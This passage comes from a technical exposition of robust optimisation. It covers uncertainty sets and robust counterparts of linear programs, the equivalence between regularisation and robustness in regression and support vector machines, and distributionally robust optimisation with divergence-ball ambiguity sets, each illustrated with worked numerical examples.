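*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) shows how small data errors can violate a constraint of the optimisation problem PILOT4 at its optimal solution. One term of 104,958 minus seven others that total 104,935 leaves 23.4, exactly the required minimum. If the seven uncertain coefficients are all 0.1% larger in magnitude than recorded, the left side falls by 105, and the shortfall is about 450% of the requirement. With random errors of up to 0.1%, the constraint fails half the time, and 18% of the time it fails by more than 150% of the requirement.

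These percentages are large partly because the right-hand side is so small. A shortfall of 105 is only 0.1% of the size of the terms, and whether it matters depends on what the constraint represents. But the problem is general, because an optimal solution usually meets several constraints exactly, and even a small error in the wrong direction then violates them.

### Uncertainty sets and robust counterparts

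An uncertainty set U contains all the values that the unknown data may take. The robust counterpart of a linear program is the problem

min over x of cᵀx, subject to Ax ≤ b for every (A, b) in U

If the costs c are also uncertain, one minimises a new variable t subject to cᵀx ≤ t for every possible c. This definition assumes that the decision-maker must fix x before learning the data and cannot accept any constraint violation while the data lie in U. It gives no guarantee if the data fall outside U.

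Ben-Tal and colleagues illustrate the idea with a drug company that can extract an active agent from either of two raw materials. If both materials contain their nominal amounts of the agent, a gram of it costs $10,000 from the first and $9,995 from the second. Under the usual solution, the company therefore buys only the second material and expects a profit of $8,820. However, the second material may contain 2% less of the agent than its nominal amount, compared with 0.5% less for the first. If the second material falls short by 2%, the company must make less of the drug and loses more than a fifth of its profit.

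At the lowest possible contents, a gram costs $10,050 from the first material and $10,199 from the second. Under the robust solution, the company buys only the first and is guaranteed a profit of $8,295. It gives up 6% of the projected profit to avoid a possible loss of over 20%.

### The safety margin for a box, an ellipsoid and a budget

Take a single constraint aᵀx ≤ b and write the uncertain coefficients as a = ā + Pζ. Here ā holds the nominal values, ζ is a vector of errors in standard units, and the matrix P converts these errors into changes in the coefficients. With y = Pᵀx, the constraint must satisfy

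āᵀx + (max over ζ in Z of ζᵀy) ≤ b

where Z is the set of possible errors. The number yⱼ is the change in the left side per unit of error j, and the maximum is a safety margin that depends on x. Its form depends on Z.

In a box uncertainty set, each error ζⱼ lies between −1 and 1. In the worst case, each ζⱼ is 1 or −1, with the same sign as yⱼ, so the margin is the sum of the |yⱼ|, or ‖Pᵀx‖₁. Replacing each |yⱼ| by a new variable uⱼ with −uⱼ ≤ yⱼ ≤ uⱼ gives a linear program.

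**Ellipsoid.** The errors satisfy ‖ζ‖₂ ≤ Ω, so a lies in an ellipsoid around ā. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

ζᵀy ≤ ‖ζ‖₂ ‖y‖₂ ≤ Ω‖y‖₂

Both sides are equal when ζ has length Ω and points in the same direction as y, so the margin is exactly Ω‖Pᵀx‖₂. The resulting problem is a second-order cone program, whose constraints can include the length of a vector.

**Budget of uncertainty.** Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim let each error lie between −1 and 1 but allow at most Γ of them to differ from zero. The worst case puts these Γ errors where the |yⱼ| are largest, and the margin is the sum of the Γ largest. This margin is also the smallest value of

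Γz + Σⱼ pⱼ, where z + pⱼ ≥ |yⱼ| and z, pⱼ ≥ 0

To see why, let z be the Γ-th largest |yⱼ| and let each pⱼ be the amount by which |yⱼ| exceeds z. The total is then the sum of the Γ largest. The constraints are linear, so the counterpart is again a linear program.

For y = (4, 3), the box requires a margin of 7, the ellipsoid with Ω = 1 a margin of 5, and the budget with Γ = 1 a margin of 4. All three counterparts are convex problems that interior-point methods can solve in polynomial time. The budget has a practical advantage over the ellipsoid because mature commercial software for linear programs can solve its counterpart.

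### Which counterparts a computer can solve

The same method works for far more than these three sets. Ben-Tal and colleagues prove that the counterpart of a linear program belongs to a class set by the description of Z:

- If linear inequalities describe Z, the counterpart is a linear program.
- If second-order cone constraints describe Z, it is a second-order cone program.
- If linear matrix inequalities describe Z, it is a semidefinite program.

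In each case the counterpart's size grows only polynomially with the sizes of the original problem and the description. The last two cases also require some point to satisfy the description strictly.

The proof uses duality. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2007), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, show the step for a set described by linear inequalities Dζ ≤ d:

max of ζᵀy over Dζ ≤ d = min of dᵀp over Dᵀp = y, p ≥ 0

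The robust constraint holds if the maximum on the left is no larger than b − āᵀx. By the equation, this is true exactly when at least one permitted p has dᵀp ≤ b − āᵀx. The solver can therefore look for one vector p along with x, instead of checking the constraint for infinitely many values of ζ.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski argue in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* that the set U doesn't need an explicit description, as long as a fast procedure can check whether given data belong to U and, if they don't, find a plane that separates them from U.

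All this depends on the constraint being linear in the errors. Finding the largest value of a linear function over a convex set is easy, but finding that of a convex function can be very hard, because it may lie at any corner and a box in L dimensions has 2^L corners. Ben-Tal and colleagues give the example of the constraint

‖x − Bζ‖₁ ≤ 1 for every ζ in the box

where B is a given positive semidefinite matrix. Even checking whether x = 0 satisfies it is NP-hard. The sum ‖Bζ‖₁ is the largest value of ηᵀBζ over all η in the box, and for such a B the largest value over both vectors occurs with η = ζ. The check therefore amounts to maximising ζᵀBζ over a box, a problem that is NP-hard to solve even to within 4%.

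Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, list other hard cases, among them convex quadratic constraints with a box and semidefinite constraints with an ellipsoid. For the quadratic case they give a semidefinite program as a substitute. Every solution of the substitute is robust, and any x that it wrongly excludes would stop being robust if the errors were π/2 (about 1.57) times as large. Since people seldom know the size of their errors that precisely, little is lost. (Least squares with uncertain inputs is another quadratic problem, and the next section shows that some versions of it are easy.)

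### A probability guarantee for the ellipsoid

The box covers the case in which every error takes its worst value at once. If the errors are independent, this almost never happens, and a much smaller margin is nearly as safe.

Suppose that the errors ζⱼ are independent, symmetric about zero and never larger than 1 in size. Let S = Σ yⱼζⱼ be their total effect on the constraint. If x satisfies the robust constraint for the ellipsoid, the true constraint can fail only when S exceeds the margin Ω‖y‖₂. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality gives

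P(S > Ω‖y‖₂) ≤ e^(−sΩ‖y‖₂) × E[e^(sS)]

Because the errors are independent, E[e^(sS)] is the product of the averages E[e^(tζⱼ)] with t = syⱼ. By symmetry each of these equals E[cosh(tζⱼ)], which is at most cosh(t) because ζⱼ is no larger than 1. Comparing the power series term by term shows that cosh(t) ≤ e^(t²/2). The product is therefore at most e^(s²‖y‖₂²/2), and the whole bound is

exp(−sΩ‖y‖₂ + s²‖y‖₂²/2)

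It is smallest at s = Ω/‖y‖₂, where it equals exp(−Ω²/2). Ben-Tal and colleagues show that the errors need not be symmetrically distributed, as long as each averages zero.

Now compare the sets for a constraint with 100 uncertain terms, each with yⱼ = 1:

| Set | Margin | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 100 | 0 |
| Ellipsoid, Ω = 3 | 3 × √100 = 30 | at most 1.1% |
| Budget, Γ = 30 | 30 | at most 1.1% |

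The bound for the budget is exp(−Γ²/(2L)) for L uncertain terms. If every error is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the actual chance that the total exceeds 30 is about 0.09%, so the guarantee is conservative. With 10,000 terms, the box would require a margin of 10,000 and the ellipsoid would require 300.

A modest increase in Ω greatly reduces the bound on the probability of failure. Raising Ω to 5.26 reduces the bound to one in a million, and raising it to 7.44 reduces it to one in a trillion. The guarantee applies to each constraint separately, so keeping the total failure probability within 1% for a problem with 1,000 uncertain constraints requires a bound of 0.00001 for each, or Ω = 4.8.

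With only a few terms, an ellipsoid can require a larger margin than the box. For four unit terms and Ω = 3, the ellipsoid requires a margin of 6, although the errors can never add up to more than 4. Letting Z be the intersection of the ellipsoid and the box fixes this, because the intersection keeps the guarantee and never requires a larger margin than either set alone.

The ellipsoid can protect against errors it doesn't contain because the constraint depends only on the component of the errors along y. When 100 errors are each +1 or −1, the error vector always has length 10, so a ball of radius 3 contains none of the possible vectors. But the component along y has a standard deviation of 1 and rarely exceeds 3. This guarantee holds only if the errors don't depend on the decision. An adversary who sees x first can set every error to its worst value, and only the box protects against that.

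The independence of the errors matters just as much. If all 100 errors are the same random sign, their total is +100 half the time, and a margin of 30 fails with probability 50% instead of 1.1%. The user must then rebuild P so that each shared cause appears as a single error. With one common cause, y is the single number 100, and the ellipsoid does not allow a smaller margin than the box.

Instead of using an uncertainty set, one could require the constraint to hold with a given probability, say 99.9%. Such a chance constraint is usually much harder to handle. Even for independent errors uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, computing the probability of failure exactly is NP-hard, and the decisions that meet the requirement may not form a convex set. Simulation can estimate the probability, but only with enough samples to observe some failures. The robust counterpart for an ellipsoidal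 set is easy to solve and approximates the chance constraint, erring on the side of safety.

### An antenna and a portfolio

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski tested the box and the ellipsoid on an antenna made of 40 rings. A linear program sets each ring's amplification so that the antenna's response is between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions and as weak as possible elsewhere. Without errors in the amplifications, the best design has an unwanted response of at most 0.018. With random errors of up to 0.1%, the unwanted response in 100 simulations was between 97 and 536, which makes the antenna useless. As in PILOT4, the design relies on huge terms that nearly cancel.

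The robust design for a box has an unwanted response of 0.110, and the one for an ellipsoid has 0.065. Errors of 0.1% hardly change either figure. With errors of 2%, twenty times what the designs allowed for, the ellipsoidal design's unwanted response was still at most 0.071.

In another example, by Ben-Tal and colleagues, an investor divides money between a bank account that pays 5% and 199 riskier assets with higher average returns. The investor wants the highest return that the portfolio will reach with at least 99.5% probability. With the box, the investor puts everything in the bank, because every other asset's worst return is below 5%. The budget guarantees 10%, and the intersection of ellipsoid and box guarantees 12%.

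In a simulation, the 12% portfolio missed its target about a tenth as often as allowed. Reducing Ω from 3.26 to 2.59 raised the guaranteed return to 14.7%, with a simulated failure rate of 0.47%. But the example assumes that the assets' returns are independent. Real shares tend to fall together, so an investor who used these numbers would have a far greater than 0.5% chance of missing the target.

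### Decisions that can wait

The basic counterpart fixes every decision in advance, but in many plans some decisions come after part of the data is known. Suppose a shop sells between 80 and 120 units a month. It places one order before each of two months, must never run out, and wants as little stock as possible left at the end. If it fixes both orders in advance, they must total 240. If it then sells only 80 units each month, it has 80 left.

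If the second order can depend on the first month's sales, the shop can order 120 units at first and then exactly as many as it sold. It begins the second month with 120 units and ends with at most 40. The worst-case leftover stock is half as large as before, although the range of possible demand is the same.

In an adjustable robust counterpart, such a decision is a function y(ζ) of the data that will be known by then. Optimising over all functions is generally intractable, so Ben-Tal and colleagues recommend affine decision rules:

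y(ζ) = q + Rζ

The solver chooses the vector q and the matrix R in advance, and the rule gives the decision once ζ is known. If a decision must not depend on later data, the corresponding entries of R are set to zero. If the coefficients that multiply y are certain, each constraint remains linear in ζ after the rule is substituted for y, and the tractability theorem applies as before. The shop's second order is an affine rule, and in this example no other rule does better.

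Affine rules can also fail completely. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski describe a problem with an unknown number a between 0.5 and 1.5 and these constraints:

x₁ + x₂ = 1, ax₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + (2 − a)x₂ ≥ 1, x₁, x₂ ≥ 0

The problem has a solution for any known a, namely (1, 0) if a is at least 1 and (0, 1) if it is smaller. The basic counterpart has no solution because it requires the second constraint to hold at a = 0.5 and the third at a = 1.5, although these two values can't occur together. A decision that may depend on a solves the problem, but it has to jump from (0, 1) to (1, 0) when a reaches 1, which an affine rule can't do because it is continuous.

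A common modelling mistake is to treat an adjustable variable as fixed. With exact data, aᵀx ≤ b is equivalent to aᵀx + s = b with an extra variable s ≥ 0. When the data are uncertain, a fixed s can't satisfy the equation for every a, so the robust version may have no solution even when the original inequality does. Since s is the gap between aᵀx and b, it should depend on the data. It is simplest to keep the inequality.

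Longer sequences of decisions arise in reinforcement learning, where the uncertain data are the probabilities of moving between situations; a later section covers these.

### Is robust optimisation too cautious?

With the box as its uncertainty set, robust optimisation often sacrifices performance to protect against events that will hardly ever happen, as the portfolio shows. This is the usual objection to the method, but the caution comes from the choice of set, so a user who finds a solution too cautious can choose a smaller set.

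Robust optimisation often adds no pessimism beyond that of the set U itself. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski proved this for problems in which the errors in different constraints are unrelated and the possible solutions are bounded. The optimal value of the robust problem then equals the optimal value for the worst data in U, so waiting to learn the data before deciding would not improve the worst-case result. The shop gained from waiting because the same demand appears in several of its constraints.

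In tests, protection often worsens the objective value only slightly. In the NETLIB study, robust solutions "nearly lose nothing in optimality", and protection against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective value by more than 1%. This is better evidence than the antenna example because other people had assembled the problems. The result also depends on how small the errors are, and protecting the same problems against errors of 10% might worsen the objective value substantially.

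Bertsimas and colleagues report simulations that compare robust optimisation with dynamic programming, which minimises the expected cost under an assumed distribution of demand, on an inventory problem. The two methods performed almost equally well when the assumed distribution was correct, but when only its mean and variance were correct, the robust method did better by 10–13% at the highest levels of variability.

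Past data can help to choose the set. One natural shape comes from the estimated covariance matrix Σ̂ of the coefficients. If PPᵀ = Σ̂, the margin Ω‖Pᵀx‖₂ equals

Ω√(xᵀΣ̂x)

which is Ω times the estimated standard deviation of aᵀx. Outliers can inflate Σ̂ and make the set needlessly large, so the robust estimators of the earlier sections are useful here too.

Data that played no part in estimating the ellipsoid's shape can then determine its size. With 99 such observations, we can make the ellipsoid just large enough to include the 95 closest to its centre. A new observation from the same distribution is equally likely to have any rank in distance among the 100, so it falls inside with probability at least 95%. A solution that is robust over this set therefore fails no more than 5% of the time, whatever the distribution.

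However, this method brings back some of the excess caution. For 100 independent normal coefficients, an ellipsoid that contains 95% of the observations has a radius of about 11.2 standard deviations, whereas a single constraint with a fixed x needs a margin of only 1.64. Testing the decision instead of the set is less conservative. The user solves the problem for several values of Ω, counts how often each solution violates the constraint on held-out data, and keeps the smallest Ω that is safe enough. A final check requires fresh data, because the held-out sample was used to choose Ω. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, this check needs tens of thousands of observations.

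Both methods assume that the future will resemble the data used for calibration, so a set learned from calm years can be far too small in a crisis. Ben-Tal and colleagues offer partial protection with a "globalized" counterpart. It allows constraint violations when the data fall outside U, but limits them to a chosen multiple of the distance from U, so the plan deteriorates gradually.

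## When is regularisation the same thing as robustness?

Regularisation adds a penalty on the size of a model's parameters to the training objective. It is a standard defence against overfitting, because overfitted models often have large coefficients that nearly cancel. In linear regression, let A be the data matrix, with one row per example and one column per input, b the outputs and x the coefficients. Two common versions are

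ridge: min over x of ‖Ax − b‖₂² + α‖x‖₂²

Lasso: min over x of ‖Ax − b‖₂² + α‖x‖₁

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and α sets the strength of the penalty. Neither formula mentions uncertain data, but robust optimisation leads to almost the same problems.

### The basic identity

Suppose that the true matrix is A + Δ. The error Δ is unknown, but its Frobenius norm ‖Δ‖_F, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most ρ. For any fixed x,

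max over ‖Δ‖_F ≤ ρ of ‖(A + Δ)x − b‖₂ = ‖Ax − b‖₂ + ρ‖x‖₂

To prove this, write r = Ax − b. The residual after the error is r + Δx. By the triangle inequality its length is at most ‖r‖₂ + ‖Δx‖₂, and ‖Δx‖₂ is at most ‖Δ‖_F‖x‖₂, so the left side cannot exceed the right. The two are equal if some permitted Δ turns x into a vector of length ρ‖x‖₂ that points the same way as r. This one does:

Δ = ρ rxᵀ / (‖r‖₂‖x‖₂)

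Every row of this matrix is a multiple of xᵀ, so the matrix has rank one. If r is zero, any unit vector can replace r/‖r‖₂. Maximising a convex function is often very hard, but here a formula gives the maximum.

For example, take two inputs that are almost identical:

A = [1, 1; 1, 1.01], b = (2, 2.1)

The coefficients (−8, 10) fit these data exactly, but their length is 12.8, so with ρ = 0.1 an error in A can produce a residual of 1.28. The coefficients (1, 1) leave a residual of (0, −0.09), and their worst-case residual is 0.09 + 0.1 × 1.41 = 0.23. For (1, 1), the formula gives a Δ with zeros in the first row and −0.0707 in both entries of the second. This Δ changes the residual to (0, −0.231), which matches the identity. The coefficients with the smallest worst-case residual are about (0.97, 1.07), for which it is 0.21.

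### Robust least squares and ridge regression

Two groups worked out this approach independently. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, let b be wrong too, by some vector δ, and set one limit ρ on the Frobenius norm of Δ and δ together. The residual is then the enlarged matrix [A + Δ, b + δ] times the vector (x, −1). Applying the identity to this longer vector gives a worst case of

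‖Ax − b‖₂ + ρ√(‖x‖₂² + 1)

*Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties* (Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues, 1997) sets separate limits on the two errors. The limit on δ, the error in b, then only adds a constant to the worst-case residual, so it does not affect the choice of x.

These objectives contain lengths, whereas ridge regression contains squared lengths. To see how the two are related, set the gradient of ‖Ax − b‖₂ + ρ‖x‖₂ to zero. The result is

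(AᵀA + αI)x = Aᵀb, with α = ρ‖Ax − b‖₂/‖x‖₂

Ridge regression solves the first equation, so the robust solution is a ridge solution whose α follows from ρ and the data. Because α and x depend on each other, Chandrasekaran and colleagues find α with a one-dimensional search. In the example, ρ = 0.1 corresponds to an α of about 0.0044.

The two methods differ where x or the residual is zero, because the gradient does not exist there. Ridge regression shrinks the coefficients but makes them all exactly zero only if Aᵀb is zero. The robust solution is zero whenever ρ is at least ‖Aᵀb‖₂/‖b‖₂, which is about 2 in the example. If some x fits the data exactly, a small enough ρ also leaves the least-squares solution unchanged. In the example, the solution stays at (−8, 10) as long as the allowed error ρ is at most 0.005.

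### Different errors give different penalties

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, limited the error in each column of A separately. If the error in column i has length at most cᵢ, the worst-case residual is

‖Ax − b‖₂ + Σᵢ cᵢ|xᵢ|

The proof is similar. Each column's error can push the residual further in the direction it already points, so the effects add up. When every column has the same error limit, the resulting problem is the Lasso, except that the residual norm isn't squared, which only changes the strength of the penalty.

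The Lasso is popular because it sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and robustness can explain why it does. Suppose there is only one input, and its column a has a component of length 3 in the direction of b. If c is 3 or more, a permitted error can remove that component and leave the input useless for predicting b, so the robust coefficient is zero. Xu and colleagues extend this to many inputs, showing that an input gets no weight if a permitted error makes it perpendicular to both b and the inputs that matter.

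Other limits on the column errors give other penalties. If only the sum of their lengths is limited, the adversary puts all the error into the column whose coefficient xᵢ has the largest absolute value, and the penalty is proportional to that |xᵢ|.

The same reasoning covers classification. A support vector machine predicts a label yᵢ of 1 or −1 from the sign of wᵀaᵢ + v, where aᵢ contains the inputs of example i. Its hinge loss is

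max(1 − yᵢ(wᵀaᵢ + v), 0)

*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), lets an adversary move each aᵢ by a vector δᵢ, as long as the lengths of all these moves add up to at most c. If no plane separates the two classes, the largest possible total loss is

Σᵢ max(1 − yᵢ(wᵀaᵢ + v), 0) + c‖w‖₂

Moving an example by δᵢ raises its loss by at most ‖w‖₂‖δᵢ‖₂, so the total loss cannot rise by more than c‖w‖₂. The adversary reaches this bound by using the whole budget c on one misclassified example. The usual support vector machine penalises ‖w‖₂² instead, which again changes only the strength of the penalty.

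The shared budget is essential. If every one of n examples could move by c, the moves could total nc, and a penalty that covered all of them would be n times as large. (Separate limits for each example lead to adversarial training, which a later section covers.)

### When the penalty only bounds the worst case

If a plane does separate the classes, the formula for the support vector machine can overstate the worst case. Suppose ‖w‖₂ = 1 and yᵢ(wᵀaᵢ + v) is at least 3 for every example. With c = 1, no permitted move brings this value below 2, so the worst-case loss is 0, but the formula gives 1. This matters in practice because some popular kernels, which map the inputs into a much larger space before separating them, always make the training data separable.

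*Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2014) shows when the equality holds for regression. It measures the residual by its p-norm, which is (Σᵢ|rᵢ|^p)^(1/p), or the largest absolute value when p = ∞, and limits the q-norm of the entries of Δ. With at least two examples, the worst case equals the residual's p-norm plus a fixed penalty for all data and coefficients only if p is 1, q or ∞.

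The condition fails for least squares (p = 2) when each entry of A may be wrong by up to λ (q = ∞). The adversary can then push every residual λ‖x‖₁ further from zero, which gives

√(Σᵢ(|rᵢ| + λ‖x‖₁)²) ≤ ‖r‖₂ + √n λ‖x‖₁

The two sides are equal only if all n residuals have the same size or x is zero. With 100 examples and λ‖x‖₁ = 1, if one residual is 10 and the rest are zero, the worst case is 14.8, but the bound is 20.

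| Permitted errors | Loss | Penalty | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ‖Δ‖_F at most ρ | ‖Ax − b‖₂ | ρ‖x‖₂ | yes |
| Each column by at most c | ‖Ax − b‖₂ | c‖x‖₁ | yes |
| Each entry by at most λ | ‖Ax − b‖₁ | nλ‖x‖₁ | yes |
| Each entry by at most λ | ‖Ax − b‖₂ | √n λ‖x‖₁ | upper bound |
| All examples by at most c in total | hinge | c‖w‖₂ | if not separable |

Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that when the equality fails, the robust problem and the penalised one may have no solution in common, whatever the strength of the penalty.

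They also prove that, for any norm h, the worst case over all errors Δ satisfying ‖Δz‖₂ ≤ λh(z) for every z is exactly ‖Ax − b‖₂ + λh(x). Every norm penalty therefore protects against some set of errors, so a robust interpretation is little reason to choose a particular penalty unless its set resembles the real errors.

### What the equivalence explains

The equivalence suggests why regularised models do well on new data. Xu and colleagues' paper on support vector machines treats new examples as disturbed copies of the training examples. Where possible, it pairs each new example with a training example that has the same label and lies within a distance c. Over these pairs, the average loss on the new examples is at most the average training loss plus c‖w‖₂. As both samples grow, the share of new examples that cannot be paired goes to zero.

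This proof doesn't require a measure of model complexity, but it is not very informative for samples of ordinary size. It divides the input space into cells with sides of c/√d, where d is the number of inputs, and requires far more examples than cells. With ten inputs between 0 and 1 and c = 0.5, there are over 500 million cells.

A second benefit is that practitioners can calculate the penalty's strength if they know how accurate their measurements are. Usually they try several strengths and keep the one that works best on held-out data. Suppose a sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 1,000 examples, its column of errors has a length of about 0.1 × √1000 = 3.2, so the penalty on its coefficient xᵢ is 3.2|xᵢ|. For a sensor ten times as accurate, the penalty is 0.32|xᵢ|.

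One can also leave out the penalty and model the errors directly. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) did this in an experiment with a support vector machine on wine data, using an uncertainty set designed for positive numbers, and found an effect similar to that of an explicit penalty.

However, the calculation for the sensor assumes that its errors line up with the residuals, which accidental errors rarely do. If the coefficient is 1 and the residuals have a typical size of 1, the length of the residual vector is 31.6. The worst errors raise it to 34.8, but independent random errors of the same size raise it only to about 31.8. For independent errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ in every entry of A, the average squared length is exactly

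‖Ax − b‖₂² + nσ²‖x‖₂²

This is the ridge objective with α = nσ². Random noise with no adversary therefore also leads to ridge regression, so a penalty that works well is not evidence that worst-case errors occur.

The implied errors may also have the wrong shape. Xu and colleagues point out that the standard penalty treats errors in all directions as equally large. Many practitioners rescale the inputs to equal variance, which assumes that each input's error is proportional to its spread. The mismatch is worse for images. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), small, norm-bounded perturbations cannot represent the realistic ways images vary. A change of lighting, for example, can alter every pixel by a large amount.

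The equivalence does not make regularised regression robust in Huber's sense. Blanchet and colleagues classify ridge regression and the Lasso as protection against changes that come after training, not against contaminated training data. In the earlier regression example with one bad input, least squares gives a slope of 55/10,055 instead of 1. Ridge regression gives 55/(10,055 + α), which is even further from 1.

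The Lasso also lacks a third kind of robustness, called stability, which means that leaving out one training example hardly changes the model. Xu and colleagues proved that algorithms that favour sparse solutions cannot be stable.

### Why the equivalence breaks down for deep networks

In a linear model, moving the input by a distance ε changes the output by at most ε‖w‖₂, wherever the input lies. A deep network's sensitivity varies from input to input, and the size of its weights measures that sensitivity poorly. Suppose two successive layers each multiply a positive signal by 1. Changing these weights to 10 and 0.1 does not change the output, but it raises the sum of their squares from 2 to 100.01.

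Weight decay, the usual penalty for deep networks, shrinks the weights in much the same way as ridge regression. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of weight decay and found that weight decay alone gave no robustness to small perturbations chosen to fool the network. One likely reason is that ResNet18's normalisation layers cancel changes in the scale of the weights before them.

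Adding a penalty to training on perturbed images did not solve the problem either. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that networks trained with a fast version of this method and an ℓ₂ penalty still lost their robustness in the later stages of training. Both results come from side experiments in papers on other questions, so although they show that the linear theory does not carry over automatically, they do not rule out that some penalty could work.

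For neural networks, regularisation can give a bound on sensitivity to perturbed inputs, rather than an exact equivalence with robustness. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. For a linear model it is ‖w‖₂. For a network with common activation functions, it is at most the product of the layers' largest singular values, so penalising that product limits the damage from perturbed inputs. But the bound can be very loose. If one layer multiplies two signals by 10 and 1 and the next multiplies them by 1 and 10, the product is 100, although the two layers together stretch every input by exactly 10.

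Some researchers therefore build the limit into the network instead of adding a penalty. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) surveys the first ten years of this approach. If such a network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and separates two classes by the sign of its output, an output of 0.5 guarantees that no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can change the predicted class.

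## What changes when the probability distribution itself is uncertain?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) lies between stochastic programming, which relies on a single probability distribution, and robust optimisation, which uses no probabilities. It minimises the average loss under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set 𝒬:

min over θ of max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)]

If 𝒬 contains only the distribution of the training data, DRO is the same as ERM. If 𝒬 contains every distribution on a set Z, the worst one puts all its probability on the point in Z with the highest loss, and DRO becomes robust optimisation.

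Kuhn and colleagues connect DRO with the Ellsberg paradox, a well-known finding about human choices. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mixture, even though the odds may be just as good. Someone who judges each bet by its worst plausible odds would also prefer the known urn, and DRO applies the same rule to losses.

### Sets defined by moments

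The oldest ambiguity sets fix a few averages. Scarf's seller, for example, considered every demand distribution with a given mean and variance. In 2010, Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye allowed for errors in estimating such quantities. Their set contains all distributions whose mean and covariance are close enough to those of the data, and the resulting problem is often a semidefinite program.

Blanchet and colleagues point out that a set defined by limits on the mean and covariance contains distributions very unlike the data, however large the sample and tight the limits. For example, a value at least ten standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 10²³ draws under a normal distribution, but once in 101 draws under another distribution with the same mean and variance. Including such distributions does no harm if the best decision depends only on the mean and covariance, but otherwise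 it can make distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) far too cautious. Since about 2013, most researchers have therefore used a ball, which contains all distributions within a chosen radius of the training data.

### Divergence balls reweight the examples

Suppose a model has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 10 on four examples. ERM gives each example a weight of 1/4, so the average loss is 4. An adversary may now change the weights. Let t be the ratio of an example's new weight to its old one. A φ-divergence ball of radius δ contains all reweightings with

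E[φ(t)] ≤ δ

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0, and E is the average over the original data. (Some ambiguity sets let only the shares of whole groups change; a later section covers these.)

**Chi-squared divergence.** Take φ(t) = (t − 1)²/2. The new weights must add up to 1, so t averages 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the adversary's gain is

E[tℓ] − E[ℓ] = E[(t − 1)(ℓ − E[ℓ])] ≤ √(2δ) × SD(ℓ)

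where SD is the standard deviation. The two sides are equal if t − 1 is proportional to ℓ − E[ℓ], which is possible as long as no weight becomes negative. The worst-case mean is then exactly the mean plus √(2δ) standard deviations. The four losses have a standard deviation of 3.54, so δ = 0.1 gives 4 + 0.447 × 3.54, or about 5.58.

**Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.** Take φ(t) = t log t. For any λ > 0, let Q_λ be the distribution that gives each example a weight proportional to e^(ℓ/λ). The KL divergence of any Q from Q_λ is

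KL(Q, Q_λ) = KL(Q, P) − E_Q[ℓ]/λ + log E_P[e^(ℓ/λ)]

and it cannot be negative. Rearranging, and using KL(Q, P) ≤ δ, gives

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ λδ + λ log E_P[e^(ℓ/λ)]

This inequality holds for every λ. The two sides are equal when Q = Q_λ and λ makes the divergence exactly δ, so the worst-case mean is the smallest value of the right-hand side over λ. The adversary therefore uses exponential weights. For δ = 0.1, λ is about 8.7 and the worst-case mean is 5.67. If δ exceeds log 4, the adversary can put all the weight on the largest loss, and no λ makes the divergence equal to δ.

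**Conditional value at risk (CVaR).** Here the only limit is that no weight may grow by more than a factor of 1/α. The adversary gives as much weight as it can to the largest losses, so the worst-case mean is the average of the worst share α of the data. It also equals

min over μ of μ + (1/α) E[max(ℓ − μ, 0)]

and the best μ is the cut-off between the losses that count and those that don't. If no weight may more than double, α is 1/2, and the worst-case mean is (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5.

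| Ambiguity set | Weights on 1, 2, 3 and 10 | Worst mean |
|---|---|---|
| The data alone | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 |
| Chi-squared, δ = 0.1 | 0.155, 0.187, 0.218, 0.440 | 5.58 |
| KL, δ = 0.1 | 0.162, 0.181, 0.203, 0.454 | 5.67 |
| No weight more than doubles | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 6.5 |
| All reweightings | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 10 |

In every row but the first, the adversary gives extra weight to the example with the largest loss. This helps if the example represents a situation that will become more common, but does harm if the example is an error. The next section discusses this problem.

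### Variance regularisation

For other smooth divergences the same result holds approximately when the radius is small. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the worst-case mean as

E[ℓ] + √(2δ/φ″(1)) × SD(ℓ)

plus terms that shrink faster than √δ. DRO with a small divergence ball therefore prefers models whose losses vary little from example to example.

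One could minimise this formula directly, but if the loss is convex in θ, the worst-case mean that DRO minimises is convex too, whereas the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation may not be. The formula can also rise when a loss falls. With δ = 1, it gives 9 for the losses 1, 2, 3 and 10, but 9.08 if the smallest loss falls from 1 to 0, because the spread grows. The true worst-case mean is 8.98 in both cases, since the adversary gives the example with the smallest loss no weight.

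### Estimating a worst case can take far more data

These calculations find the worst case around the sample. If the radius stays fixed as data accumulate, the target is the worst case around the true distribution P, which can be much harder to estimate than an ordinary mean. *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* (Li, 2026) shows that the difficulty depends on how fast φ(t) grows for large t.

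Suppose the loss is 1 with a small probability p and otherwise 0. If a sample contains no loss of 1, the estimated worst case is 0. But the adversary can make the rare loss more common:

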